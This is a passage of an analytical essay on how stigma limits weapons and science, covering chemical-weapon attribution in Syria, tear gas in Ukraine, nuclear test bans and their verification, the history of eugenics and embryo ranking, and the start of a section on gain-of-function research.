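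The Kafr Zeita report shows how investigators can name an attacker whom nobody caught in the act. Experts ran more than 40,000 simulations of how the cylinder fell. The results and the cylinder's flimsy cradle suggested that a helicopter had dropped it. The opposition was not known to fly any manned aircraft, and spotters interviewed by the team pointed to the government's airbase at Hama. The team also ruled out that the government's enemies had staged the scene with a cylinder from an earlier attack. Chlorine draws zinc out of brass and turns it reddish brown, but corrosion soon hides that colour. It was still visible on the broken valve in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack.

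This work took more than nine years from attack to report. By then President Bashar al-Assad had fled the country, and the new authorities gave the team full access for the first time. His government had faced some penalties before it fell. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck other Syrian targets after Douma. In 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this stopped the government while it was using gas, and E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions the claim that the norm survived intact. The denials are evidence of a stigma, but the repeated attacks show how willing a government fighting for survival was to risk it.

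Stockpiles were harder to detect than attacks. In May 2026, more than twelve years after Syria joined the Convention, inspectors reported finding dozens of chemical munitions that the country had never declared, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

### Tear gas, where degrees return

Sarin kills in tiny doses, chlorine injures far more often than it kills, and tear gas usually wears off. The Convention bans all three on the battlefield, where it forbids even riot-control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", but police may use the same agents. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines riot-control agents as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that soon fade after exposure.

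Soldiers appear to have broken this rule many times in Ukraine. The OPCW (2024) reported in November that two laboratories, working separately, had found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. This was the first confirmed use of a riot-control agent in an area of active fighting in that war (The Moscow Times (2024)). The following February, the OPCW (2025) found CS or traces of it in every grenade collected from two front-line positions. A third report in June 2025 covered seven samples, including the remains of a drone (The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*).

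The OPCW did not say who had used the gas. It was giving Ukraine technical assistance at Ukraine's request, and its team that names perpetrators has a mandate only for Syria. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. Other evidence against Russia includes a Russian battalion commander's claim in 2023 that he had dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers (University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*). In 2026 Ukraine put the number of Russian incidents at more than 12,500 (Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*), but nobody has independently confirmed most of them.

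In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on several Russian government bodies and companies over the use of riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent. This was mild compared with the threat of air strikes after Ghouta. The difference may reflect Russia's power more than the chemicals, since few governments would threaten to bomb a nuclear-armed state over tear gas. But it also fits the idea that small violations attract less condemnation, even when there are thousands of them, because no single grenade in a dugout has the impact of an attack like Ghouta.

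Incapacitating agents, which act on the central nervous system, are even harder to classify as permitted or prohibited. Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The Convention covers chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation but does not mention these agents by name. Since law enforcement is a permitted purpose, governments could argue that such an operation was legal. In 2021 the OPCW's member states decided that spraying these agents as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement.

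The stigma works better for chlorine than for tear gas, partly because only tear gas has a legitimate use that involves releasing it at people. Industry needs to make, ship and store enormous quantities of chlorine, but no legitimate customer needs to release it over a town. Governments can condemn that act without asking a water company to change anything, and the companies have no reason to defend it. A police officer and a soldier, however, may throw the same tear gas grenade for much the same reason, to drive people out of a place, so an observer has to judge whether the setting is a riot or a war.

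## Nuclear testing: condemning one step in weapons development

Weapons laboratories improve nuclear weapons gradually, and outsiders see almost none of the work. For decades, though, the laboratories also tested new designs by exploding them, and critics of the arms race could count and locate the explosions. *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, compiled by the Arms Control Association, an American disarmament group, lists 2,056 tests by eight countries since July 1945. The great majority served to develop weapons or study their effects.

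### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

Testing carried little disgrace at first. Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?* describes it as commonplace between 1945 and 1963, when countries were competing for status as world powers. But many early tests were in the open air, and wind carried the fallout across borders, so people who lived far from any test site could see themselves as victims of the testing.

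The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their nuclear tests in late 1958, and no country tested in 1959. The pause ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests. The world total reached a record 178 in 1962.

The governments then tried and failed to negotiate a complete ban, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach those who want to monitor AI. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and they could also be spies. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of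 the treaty, so compromising on five inspections might not have been enough to reach an agreement.

The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear war, attributes the treaty to protests over health and the environment. A campaign group has reason to credit protest, but the terms fit its account, since they dealt with most of the fallout and let weapons development continue. An underground explosion releases negligible fallout unless it vents to the surface, according to the United Nations. France and China did not sign, and tested in the open air for years afterwards.

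About seven in ten of all nuclear tests took place after 1963.

| Period | Tests | Countries that tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | 7 | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1950s | 291 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1960s | 706 | The same three, France, China |
| 1970s | 550 | The same five, India |
| 1980s | 439 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China |
| 1990s | 57 | The same five, India, Pakistan |
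| 2000s | 2 | North Korea |
| 2010s | 4 | North Korea |
| 2020s so far | 0 | None known |

### From a limit to a complete ban

In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that the agreement was still stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating. Under a limit like this, everyone can agree that a test took place but disagree about whether it broke the rules, because that depends on an estimate of its yield. A complete ban avoids this problem for any explosion large enough to identify.

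The chance for a comprehensive test ban came as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in 1994, while China was still testing. France resumed testing in 1995, after three years without a test, and stopped in January 1996. China held its last declared test on 29 July 1996. The talks ended eleven days later without the unanimity the conference's rules required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

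The treaty has never entered into force. It cannot do so until all 44 listed countries with nuclear weapons or the potential to build them ratify it, and Kommersant's *What Is the CTBT* counts 35 ratifications so far. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and in 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position.

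Even so, 188 countries have signed the treaty, and none of them has openly tested since. The only three countries that have openly tested since then never signed it. India and Pakistan each held two tests in May 1998, counting simultaneous explosions as one, and North Korea held six between 2006 and 2017.

After North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016, its state news agency announced that the country had "proudly joined the advanced ranks of nuclear weapons states", according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The government had said publicly what it had done and why, so observers could condemn it without an investigation. The UN Security Council responded to the country's tests with sanctions, but these did not stop the programme, and the government valued the prestige and the deterrent more than the approval it lost.

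### How the network detects a blast

An organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring system that the treaty calls for. Its head, Robert Floyd, described the system in Chernenko's interview *It Worries Me When States Allow a Return to Nuclear Testing*, for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The finished network will have 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, of which more than 90 percent are ready. They collect four kinds of evidence:

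- vibrations in the ground
- sound waves in the oceans
- infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, in the air
- radioactive particles and gases

Analysts work out where and when an event happened from the times its seismic waves reach different stations. They then have to determine what caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two usually produce different wave patterns. But mining blasts and other chemical explosions also push rock outwards. Radioactive gas can show whether an explosion was nuclear, if some of it escapes.

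The network can detect a nuclear explosion anywhere on Earth if its yield is at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The network's designers had aimed for a threshold of 1,000 tonnes. Floyd (2026) points out in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network detected all six North Korean tests.

Sometimes seismologists can rule out much smaller explosions. In one disputed case, the researcher Lars-Erik De Geer argued from traces of xenon and barium in the air that North Korea had secretly conducted two small tests in spring 2010. A Columbia University team then checked the seismic records and found that no explosion larger than one ton could have occurred, unless someone had muffled it.

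A tester can make an underground nuclear explosion harder to detect by decoupling it from the surrounding rock. NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, explains that in an ordinary underground test the device sits close against the rock, which carries the shock to distant sensors. In a decoupled test the device explodes inside a large chamber, and much less of the shock gets through. On 30 September 2026 the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests.

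How well decoupling would work in a real test depends on the geology, the construction of the chamber and whether any gas leaks out. According to Daley, opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that would make cheating easy, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but science alone could not determine how much risk to accept.

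Inspectors could resolve some doubtful cases by visiting the site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it enters into force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, where no nuclear test had taken place. Floyd expects the sensors to keep improving but says they will never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

Detecting a test also doesn't guarantee that anyone will officially name the tester. Independent experts have strong evidence that the Vela incident of 1979 was an atmospheric nuclear test, probably by Israel with South African help. No government or international body has confirmed this, so the Arms Control Association leaves it out of its count of nuclear tests.

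### What "zero yield" means

The CTBT prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It sets no minimum yield, so people call it a zero-yield treaty. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), director Daryl Kimball says that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all interpret the ban as covering any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

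When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At a steady *k* of 0.9, for example, each initial split leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 splits in total. If *k* is above 1, the number of splits grows until the material blows itself apart.

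In a subcritical experiment, each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average. Scientists typically use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium and study how it behaves. A few atoms may split, so a "zero yield" experiment can still release some nuclear energy. But the five powers interpret the test ban as allowing these experiments because the reaction cannot sustain itself.

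That gives the rule an exact physical boundary, but outsiders cannot see it. An experiment could break the rule by pushing *k* slightly above 1 for an instant, yet release less energy than the chemical explosives around it. Distant sensors could not distinguish it from a legal experiment. The norm against using nuclear weapons in war doesn't have this weakness, because even a small nuclear strike would be hard to hide.

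Some of the argument is about which tests and experiments should be allowed. Sama News' *Trump Considers Resuming US Nuclear Tests*, which relays a New York Times report, calls very small tests a legal grey area. Under the reading that Kimball describes, they are not a grey area if they start a self-sustaining reaction. Iran's envoy to the CTBTO has objected that even subcritical experiments conflict with the spirit of the treaty (Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*). The more serious dispute is over whether Russia and China are secretly conducting tests with a yield above zero.

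### Accusations and threats since 2025

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, regularly and in many ways, and the Department of War does not. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, others thought he meant missiles, and his officials did not clarify.

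On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of holding a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Floyd replied the same day that his network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level.

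A station in Kazakhstan recorded the signal. An American official put its magnitude at about 2.75 (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*), which is too weak for most people to feel. A map in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) shows that earthquakes also happen in the wider region. US intelligence agencies reportedly disagree about whether China tested at all. Terry Wallace, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said he was surprised that DiNanno had expressed no doubt in such an ambiguous field.

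China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) denied the accusation and cited Floyd's first statement in China's defence. That statement doesn't clear China, because a small or muffled explosion could have escaped identification. The accusation may be true, but nobody has independently confirmed it, and China can't easily disprove it without letting outsiders examine the site.

In March DiNanno told the Senate that the alleged Chinese tests had yields in the hundreds of tons and put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports that he had no decision to announce and did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. He said atmospheric tests had not come up in the administration's discussions. Even officials who are prepared to resume underground tests, which the 1996 treaty prohibits,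 still seem to regard the atmospheric tests banned in 1963 as out of bounds.

No government is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion in 2025 or 2026, and the September 2026 blast in Nevada was a chemical explosion. Russia says it will test if the United States does (Kommersant's *CTBTO Head Warns of a "Domino Effect" from New Nuclear Tests*). On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

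The accusations suggest that the norm still matters, since China and Russia deny testing and Washington presents its own possible tests as a response to theirs. But the accusations also show how a government can use a suspected violation that nobody can confirm or rule out to justify violating the norm openly.

### Weapons development without explosions

Since 1994 the United States has replaced underground tests with supercomputer models and other laboratory tools, at a cost of billions of dollars, and officials certify every year that the arsenal works. Scientists can check the models against subcritical experiments and records from the 1,030 American tests. The United States is also developing the W93, a new warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and plans to avoid an explosive test by basing the warhead's nuclear parts on designs it has already tested. China has greatly enlarged its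 arsenal without an acknowledged test since 1996.

The norm stopped nuclear test explosions but did not stop weapons development. Some of this may reflect convenience more than stigma, since the great powers gave up testing when the Cold War was ending and they had less need of new weapons. But the United States held its last test in 1992, two years before the programme that replaced testing, so it stopped before testing was obsolete. Its laboratories then had a strong reason to make testing unnecessary.

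A very simple bomb may never have needed a test, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested its design. For more advanced weapons, models are a weaker substitute for testing when a country has few past tests to supply data. China has acknowledged 45 tests and North Korea six. Experts interviewed for Defense News (Losey 2025, *Experts*) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed testing, and to use the opportunity to catch up. The ban therefore favours the United States, which has tested most, and gives it a selfish reason to keep the ban. Some American specialists nevertheless want new tests to make sure that ageing warheads still work.

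A norm can slow a gradual process by forbidding a visible step that the process needs, but it becomes less effective as people learn to do without that step. Daley sees a similar weakness in using large AI training runs as a warning sign, because developers can also improve a system's abilities without a new run. The substitute for nuclear testing took decades of work and drew on the results of more than a thousand explosions.

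## Eugenics: the disgrace of a whole scientific programme

The norms against gas, nuclear use and nuclear testing each forbid an act, but the taboo on eugenics seems to cover a whole line of science. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for the attempt to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. His followers once had laboratories, laws and public support in many countries. Today, calling a geneticist's work eugenic is a serious accusation. If disgrace ended the eugenics programme, it might also work against other gradual and widespread activities.

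### Eugenics before the war

Galton thought of eugenics as a kinder substitute for natural selection, which produces too many creatures and kills most of them. *Eugenics and the Modern World* (Levine and Bashford, 2010) describes two approaches. Positive eugenics encouraged supposedly superior people to have more children, through family allowances or "fitter family" contests. Negative eugenics aimed to stop others from having any, by restricting marriage, confining people to institutions or sterilizing them. Both approaches attracted conservatives, socialists, feminists and liberal reformers.

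Eugenics also had scientific standing. Librarians using the Dewey Decimal system classed it as a biological science from 1911 until the 1950s (Paul, 2016, *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics*). Galton, Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher developed statistical methods that scientists still use. But the quality of the work varied, and researchers at Pearson's London laboratory openly scorned the family histories that American eugenicists published as evidence of inherited feeble-mindedness.

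Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and Washington and California followed two years later. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, the movement's research centre in New York State, drafted a model law. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, a medical history article, the model law covered epileptics, alcoholics, and blind, deaf and poor people, among others. Virginia based its 1924 law on his draft, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. About two-thirds of American states eventually passed sterilization laws. In Britain, where eugenics began, a sterilization bill failed in Parliament in 1931.

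Historians usually estimate that American surgeons sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California. Germany sterilized far more in little more than a decade.

| Place | Law in force | People sterilized (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1924–1974 | 8,000 |
| Alberta | 1928–1972 | 2,800 |
| Germany | 1934–1945 | 400,000 |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | 63,000 |
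| Japan | 1948–1996 | 25,000 |

The Swedish figure includes many operations that patients formally agreed to, sometimes under pressure. Germany sterilized mainly disabled Germans, and in 1939 the government also began killing disabled people, starting with children.

### Did Nazi crimes end eugenics?

According to the usual account, better science weakened eugenics in the 1920s and 1930s, and horror at Nazi crimes then ended it. The first claim is partly true. In 1927 the biologist Raymond Pearl called eugenics a "mingled mess" of poor scholarship and appeals to class and race prejudice. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) shows that such critics had professional as well as moral motives. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, for example, warned that acting too early on so little knowledge would discredit his own field.

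Genetics also suggested that sterilization would achieve very little. Suppose a disease affects only people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents, and 1 percent of the copies of that gene in the population are faulty. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, one person in 10,000 will have the disease (0.01 × 0.01). But about one in 50 will carry a single faulty copy without symptoms (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so there are 198 healthy carriers for every patient. Sterilizing every patient in every generation would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to halve the share of faulty copies.

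These criticisms did not stop legislators. Paul notes that most of the world's sterilization laws date from the 1930s or later, after eugenics had supposedly begun to decline. Historians once thought the Great Depression hurt the movement, because so many respectable people became poor. They now think it helped, because sterilizing people looked cheaper than supporting them and their children.

The war did not suddenly turn people against eugenics either. American sterilizations fell during the war, but *The Adapting Eugenics Movement After WWII*, a university course page, attributes this to a shortage of surgeons, many of whom were in the armed forces. At the Nuremberg Doctors' Trial of 1946–47, prosecutors charged German doctors over experiments on prisoners, including sterilization experiments, and over the killing of disabled people, but charged no one over the ordinary sterilizations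 under the German law. Most of the doctors guilty of Nazi crimes went on practising after the war, according to Moses and Stone's *Eugenics and genocide*.

In 1950 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, issued a statement that called race more a social myth than a biological fact. Geneticists and anthropologists objected to parts of it, and a second panel wrote a more cautious version in 1951. Both rejected the ranking of races, but neither condemned eugenics itself. UNESCO's first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, was a eugenicist. In 1946 he had written that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but that UNESCO should help make the "unthinkable" thinkable.

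Democratic governments went on sterilizing people. Japan passed its sterilization law in 1948, under Allied occupation. In Finland, compulsory sterilizations peaked between 1956 and 1963, according to *Reproductive justice for the haunted Nordic welfare state*. Finnish doctors had by then replaced the term "racial hygiene" with "heritage hygiene" and regarded the operations as ordinary medicine. In the American South, surgeons secretly removed the wombs of poor Black women so often that the operations became known as "Mississippi appendectomies".

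Most countries with sterilization laws repealed them only in the 1970s, about thirty years after the world learned of the Nazi crimes. The growth of civil rights, women's rights and patients' rights in between probably mattered at least as much as the memory of those crimes.

This delay is awkward for the idea that discrete acts attract stigma. A compulsory sterilization is among the easiest acts to attribute, because it happens on a known date, a known surgeon performs it, and there is often a signed order stating the purpose. But officials and doctors saw it as treatment or welfare, and the people who objected most had little power. The operation could also be welcome. Paul cites research showing that some women worked with their doctors to use the sterilization laws to get contraception they could not otherwise obtain. Outsiders could tell voluntary operations from forced ones only by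 finding out whether the patient had really consented.

### Changing the name

Geneticists began to avoid the word "eugenics" well before governments abandoned the practice. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who opposed eugenics, renamed the journal *Annals of Eugenics* as *Annals of Human Genetics* in the 1950s. In 1961 he complained that the "stigma of eugenics" hampered his field, and asked his university to change his title, Galton Professor of Eugenics. *Race biology* recounts that Nordic university departments changed their names in the 1950s.

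Penrose used a new name to separate genetics from a movement he disliked. Frederick Osborn, who led the American Eugenics Society, wanted to save the movement. He denounced the older eugenicists for their class prejudice and said that Nazi policies no more deserved the name "eugenics" than the Soviet system deserved the name "democracy". He privately advised colleagues not to call themselves scientists, because this would antagonize specialists.

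Osborn also pursued eugenic aims without mentioning them. Surveys showed that poorer people wanted contraception, and he and his allies still assumed that social status roughly reflected genetic quality. They therefore expected wider access to birth control to improve the nation's heredity, and they could promote it simply as welfare. In the 1950s Osborn helped run the Population Council, a leading American body for population research, where he secured money for medical genetics. His society's journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*, became *Social Biology* in 1969, and the society dropped "eugenics" from its name in the early 1970s.

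The stigma probably hindered research that might have linked genetics and demography. In 1953 James Neel, a leading American human geneticist, refused Osborn's invitation to join the society. He said he did not question its objectives, but he doubted the time had come to act on them and disliked the connotations of "eugenics". Demographers left genetics out of their work, partly to distance themselves from the past. In 1965 three scientists who wanted the fields to cooperate complained that demographers and geneticists were "abysmally ignorant" of each other's work. Some of the avoidance, however, reflected sincere doubts about the science.

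The penalty seems to have been lighter in Britain. Robert Edwards, whose work led to the first birth by in vitro fertilization in 1978, was a long-standing member of the Eugenics Society, according to *Legacies of Eugenics* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The society kept its name until 1989, and Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010.

Outside these professions, eugenics seems to have been obscure before it became shameful. The historian Mark Haller, who published a book about it in 1963, later recalled that the subject had felt like phrenology or witchcraft. Then, in the late 1960s, the physicist William Shockley and the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that racial differences in IQ were largely genetic. Students protested, and historians began to study the earlier movement in earnest. During these years, a generation after the war, people began using the word to attack political opponents.

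Association with eugenics can still damage a person's reputation. In 2018 the British journalist Toby Young resigned from the board of England's new university regulator, days after his appointment. He had earlier proposed offering poor parents free embryo selection for intelligence, which he called "progressive eugenics". But The Conversation's *Progressive eugenics is hardly history* also mentions complaints about his other comments and tweets, so the proposal may not have been the reason he resigned.

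### Where historians differ

Whether eugenics ended depends partly on what the word covers. Most historians writing in the 1960s and 1970s equated it with state policy, especially sterilization and immigration laws, and thought it had collapsed in the 1930s.

Daniel Kevles's *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985) argued that the Holocaust had made eugenics "virtually a dirty word", but that some of its aims survived in medicine. Kevles continued his history up to his own time and described prenatal diagnosis and the screening of prospective parents as a "new eugenics", a term he did not mean as an insult.

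Alison Bashford's *Where did eugenics go?* (2012) traces connections from eugenics to genetic counselling, infertility research and medical genetics. Other historians go further, including Wendy Kline, who places the movement's golden age after the date when most accounts say it disappeared.

Paul agrees that sterilization continued after the war, but she thinks the new chronology also comes from an unstated change in the definition of eugenics. Her example is Paul Popenoe, a eugenicist who supported the Nazi sterilization law and who opened a marriage counselling institute in Los Angeles in 1930. Earlier historians thought he had left eugenics behind, because counselling was neither racist nor coercive. Later historians saw him as pursuing the same goal by more acceptable means, partly because they had some new evidence, but also because they used "eugenics" in a broader sense.

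Paul's point makes it hard to say that a whole programme became taboo. Most former supporters of eugenics did abandon compulsory sterilization and the ranking of races, though slowly. But under a broader definition, eugenics includes any use of knowledge of heredity to influence which children are born, and hospitals do this every day. Doctors offer prenatal tests for Down's syndrome, and many patients end the pregnancy after a positive result. Most of those patients are thinking about their own families rather than the genes of the population, and the law leaves the choice to them. Some disability campaigners nevertheless think the practice reflects the old judgment about whose lives are worth having.

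These different ideas of what was wrong with eugenics lead to opposite policies. People who think the wrong was coercion often want the state to keep out of reproductive decisions. Those who object to eugenicists' attitude towards disability may want the state to restrict some of parents' choices.

### Japan's late reckoning

Japan's Eugenic Protection Law, in force until 1996, was meant to prevent the birth of "inferior descendants". TRT World's *Japan passes a law to compensate victims of forced sterilisations* reports that doctors sterilized about 25,000 people under it, at least 16,500 of them without consent. Boards of officials could order the operation after a review that was often cursory. The victims included people with disabilities, mental illness or leprosy, and some who had merely behaved badly. About 59,000 people had abortions under the law.

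Japanese governments long maintained that the operations had been legal at the time. In 2019 parliament apologized and offered each victim 3.2 million yen, then about $29,000. Many victims considered this inadequate and sued for damages. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. It held that the law had been unconstitutional from the start and that the state could not escape liability on the grounds that more than twenty years had passed.

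Parliament then passed a more generous compensation law, which took effect in January 2025. It offers 15 million yen to each person who was sterilized and 5 million to a spouse. *旧優生保護法の補償審査* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that officials had received 2,847 claims and approved 2,061 by the end of September 2026. Of those approvals, 933 were for people who had themselves been sterilized, fewer than 4 percent of the estimated total. Many victims have died. Records are missing for others, and a review panel accepts testimony that is reasonably plausible given the conditions of the time.

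Shame also keeps some survivors from coming forward. In January 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a group of victims that the government's responsibility was "extremely grave". Their lawyer, Koji Niisato, said afterwards that others might still be unable to speak out because eugenic attitudes persist (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims*). The programme stigmatized the people it sterilized, and some of them still live with that stigma thirty years after the law ended.

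### Ranking embryos

Parents who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from. Clinics have long been able to test these for abnormal chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Several American companies now also rank embryos by predicted traits. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). A rival, Herasight, offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ (Stein (2026), *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Both launched their embryo services in 2025.

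The rankings use polygenic scores, which add up thousands of small genetic effects on a trait. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, on the appeal of a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". The likely gain is much smaller. Suppose a score accounts for 5 percent of the variation in IQ, and a couple has five embryos. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points (15 × √(0.05 ÷ 2)). On average, the highest-scoring of the five would be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of just under three points over picking at random.

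The real gain may be even smaller, because the scores partly reflect where people live and how well off they are, rather than biology. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestry is poorly represented in the data. In *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, Martschenko and Trejo think customers get almost nothing for their money for most traits. But they expect the predictions to improve, and worry that only the rich will benefit. A single IVF cycle costs $15,000 to $20,000 in the United States, and one company charges up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos.

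Critics disagree about whether the main problem with ranking embryos is that it doesn't work or that it might. Ball (2026) argues in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’* that letting parents pick the most genetically acceptable embryo is sinister and should be called eugenics. The history gives this view some support. Levine and Bashford argue that eugenics always rested on a judgment that some lives are worth more than others, and ranking embryos by predicted intelligence can easily look like such a judgment. Coercion was never essential to eugenics, since Galton's followers also promoted voluntary measures. In the 1950s the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed that couples use sperm from outstanding men, which obviously resembles choosing the embryo with the best score.

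The case against the label is that parents make the choice, and do so for the sake of their own child. Nobody stops the customers of Nucleus or Herasight from having children, or tells them which embryo to use. Levine and Bashford also observe that eugenicists cared less about making individuals happier or healthier than about changing whole populations. A couple who want to avoid a high risk of heart disease may have no opinion about the genetics of the population.

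This defence is strong against the charge of coercion but weaker against the concern about attitudes. Parents' separate choices can still add up to a change in the population, and the market can push parents towards the same choices. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies like Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. That pressure is real, but it is much milder than a sterilization order, and calling both "eugenics" makes the difference harder to see.

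The spread of the practice suggests that the taboo covers the word "eugenics" and a set of identifiable abuses, rather than the whole programme of shaping heredity. Almost everyone would condemn an American government that ordered poor women to be sterilized, or a company that ranked embryos by race. But companies can openly sell predictions of a future child's intelligence, the trait that most preoccupied the old eugenicists, and their opponents have to argue that this counts as eugenics.

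British law is stricter, allowing clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that the fertility regulator has approved. Clinics may not select embryos by predicted IQ. Officials must decide which conditions are serious enough to approve, but they can do this without agreeing on what eugenics is.

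## Gain-of-function research: a dispute over what is being condemned

People are arguing over what "gain-of-function research" means while the work continues and researchers' funding depends on the answer, whereas they argued over what "eugenics" covers mostly after the eugenics laws were gone. Many biologists use "gain-of-function" to describe a common type of experiment. In politics it usually means making a virus more dangerous, and since COVID-19 people have also used it as an accusation.

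### What the phrase covers

A microbe gains a function when a genetic change lets it do something new or do something better. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, applies the term "gain-of-function" to research that alters infectious agents or toxins so that they cause more disease, spread more easily or infect more kinds of host. Scientists do this to try to predict how viruses will evolve, and to design vaccines and other countermeasures.

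Many such gains pose little danger to the public. Vaccine makers want flu strains that grow well in chicken eggs, and researchers adapt human viruses to mice so they can test drugs on infected animals. But similar methods could make a virus that rarely infects people better at spreading among them.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against risky experiments, thinks dangerous gain-of-function research is easy to distinguish from the rest. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) argues that the controversy was always about the "dangerous" kind, which makes microbes more harmful. He opposes making new threats in the laboratory but defends work on dangerous viruses that already exist in nature. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, for example, earlier research allowed scientists to reassure the public that it passes between people only with difficulty. His examples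 are clear enough, but a funding agency has to decide whether to support an experiment before anyone knows for certain what the altered microbe will be able to do.

### The flu experiments of 2011

In late 2011, two teams announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States and Japan. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. The experiments suggested that it could evolve to spread more easily between people.

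Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon. A US government advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after the authors revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012.

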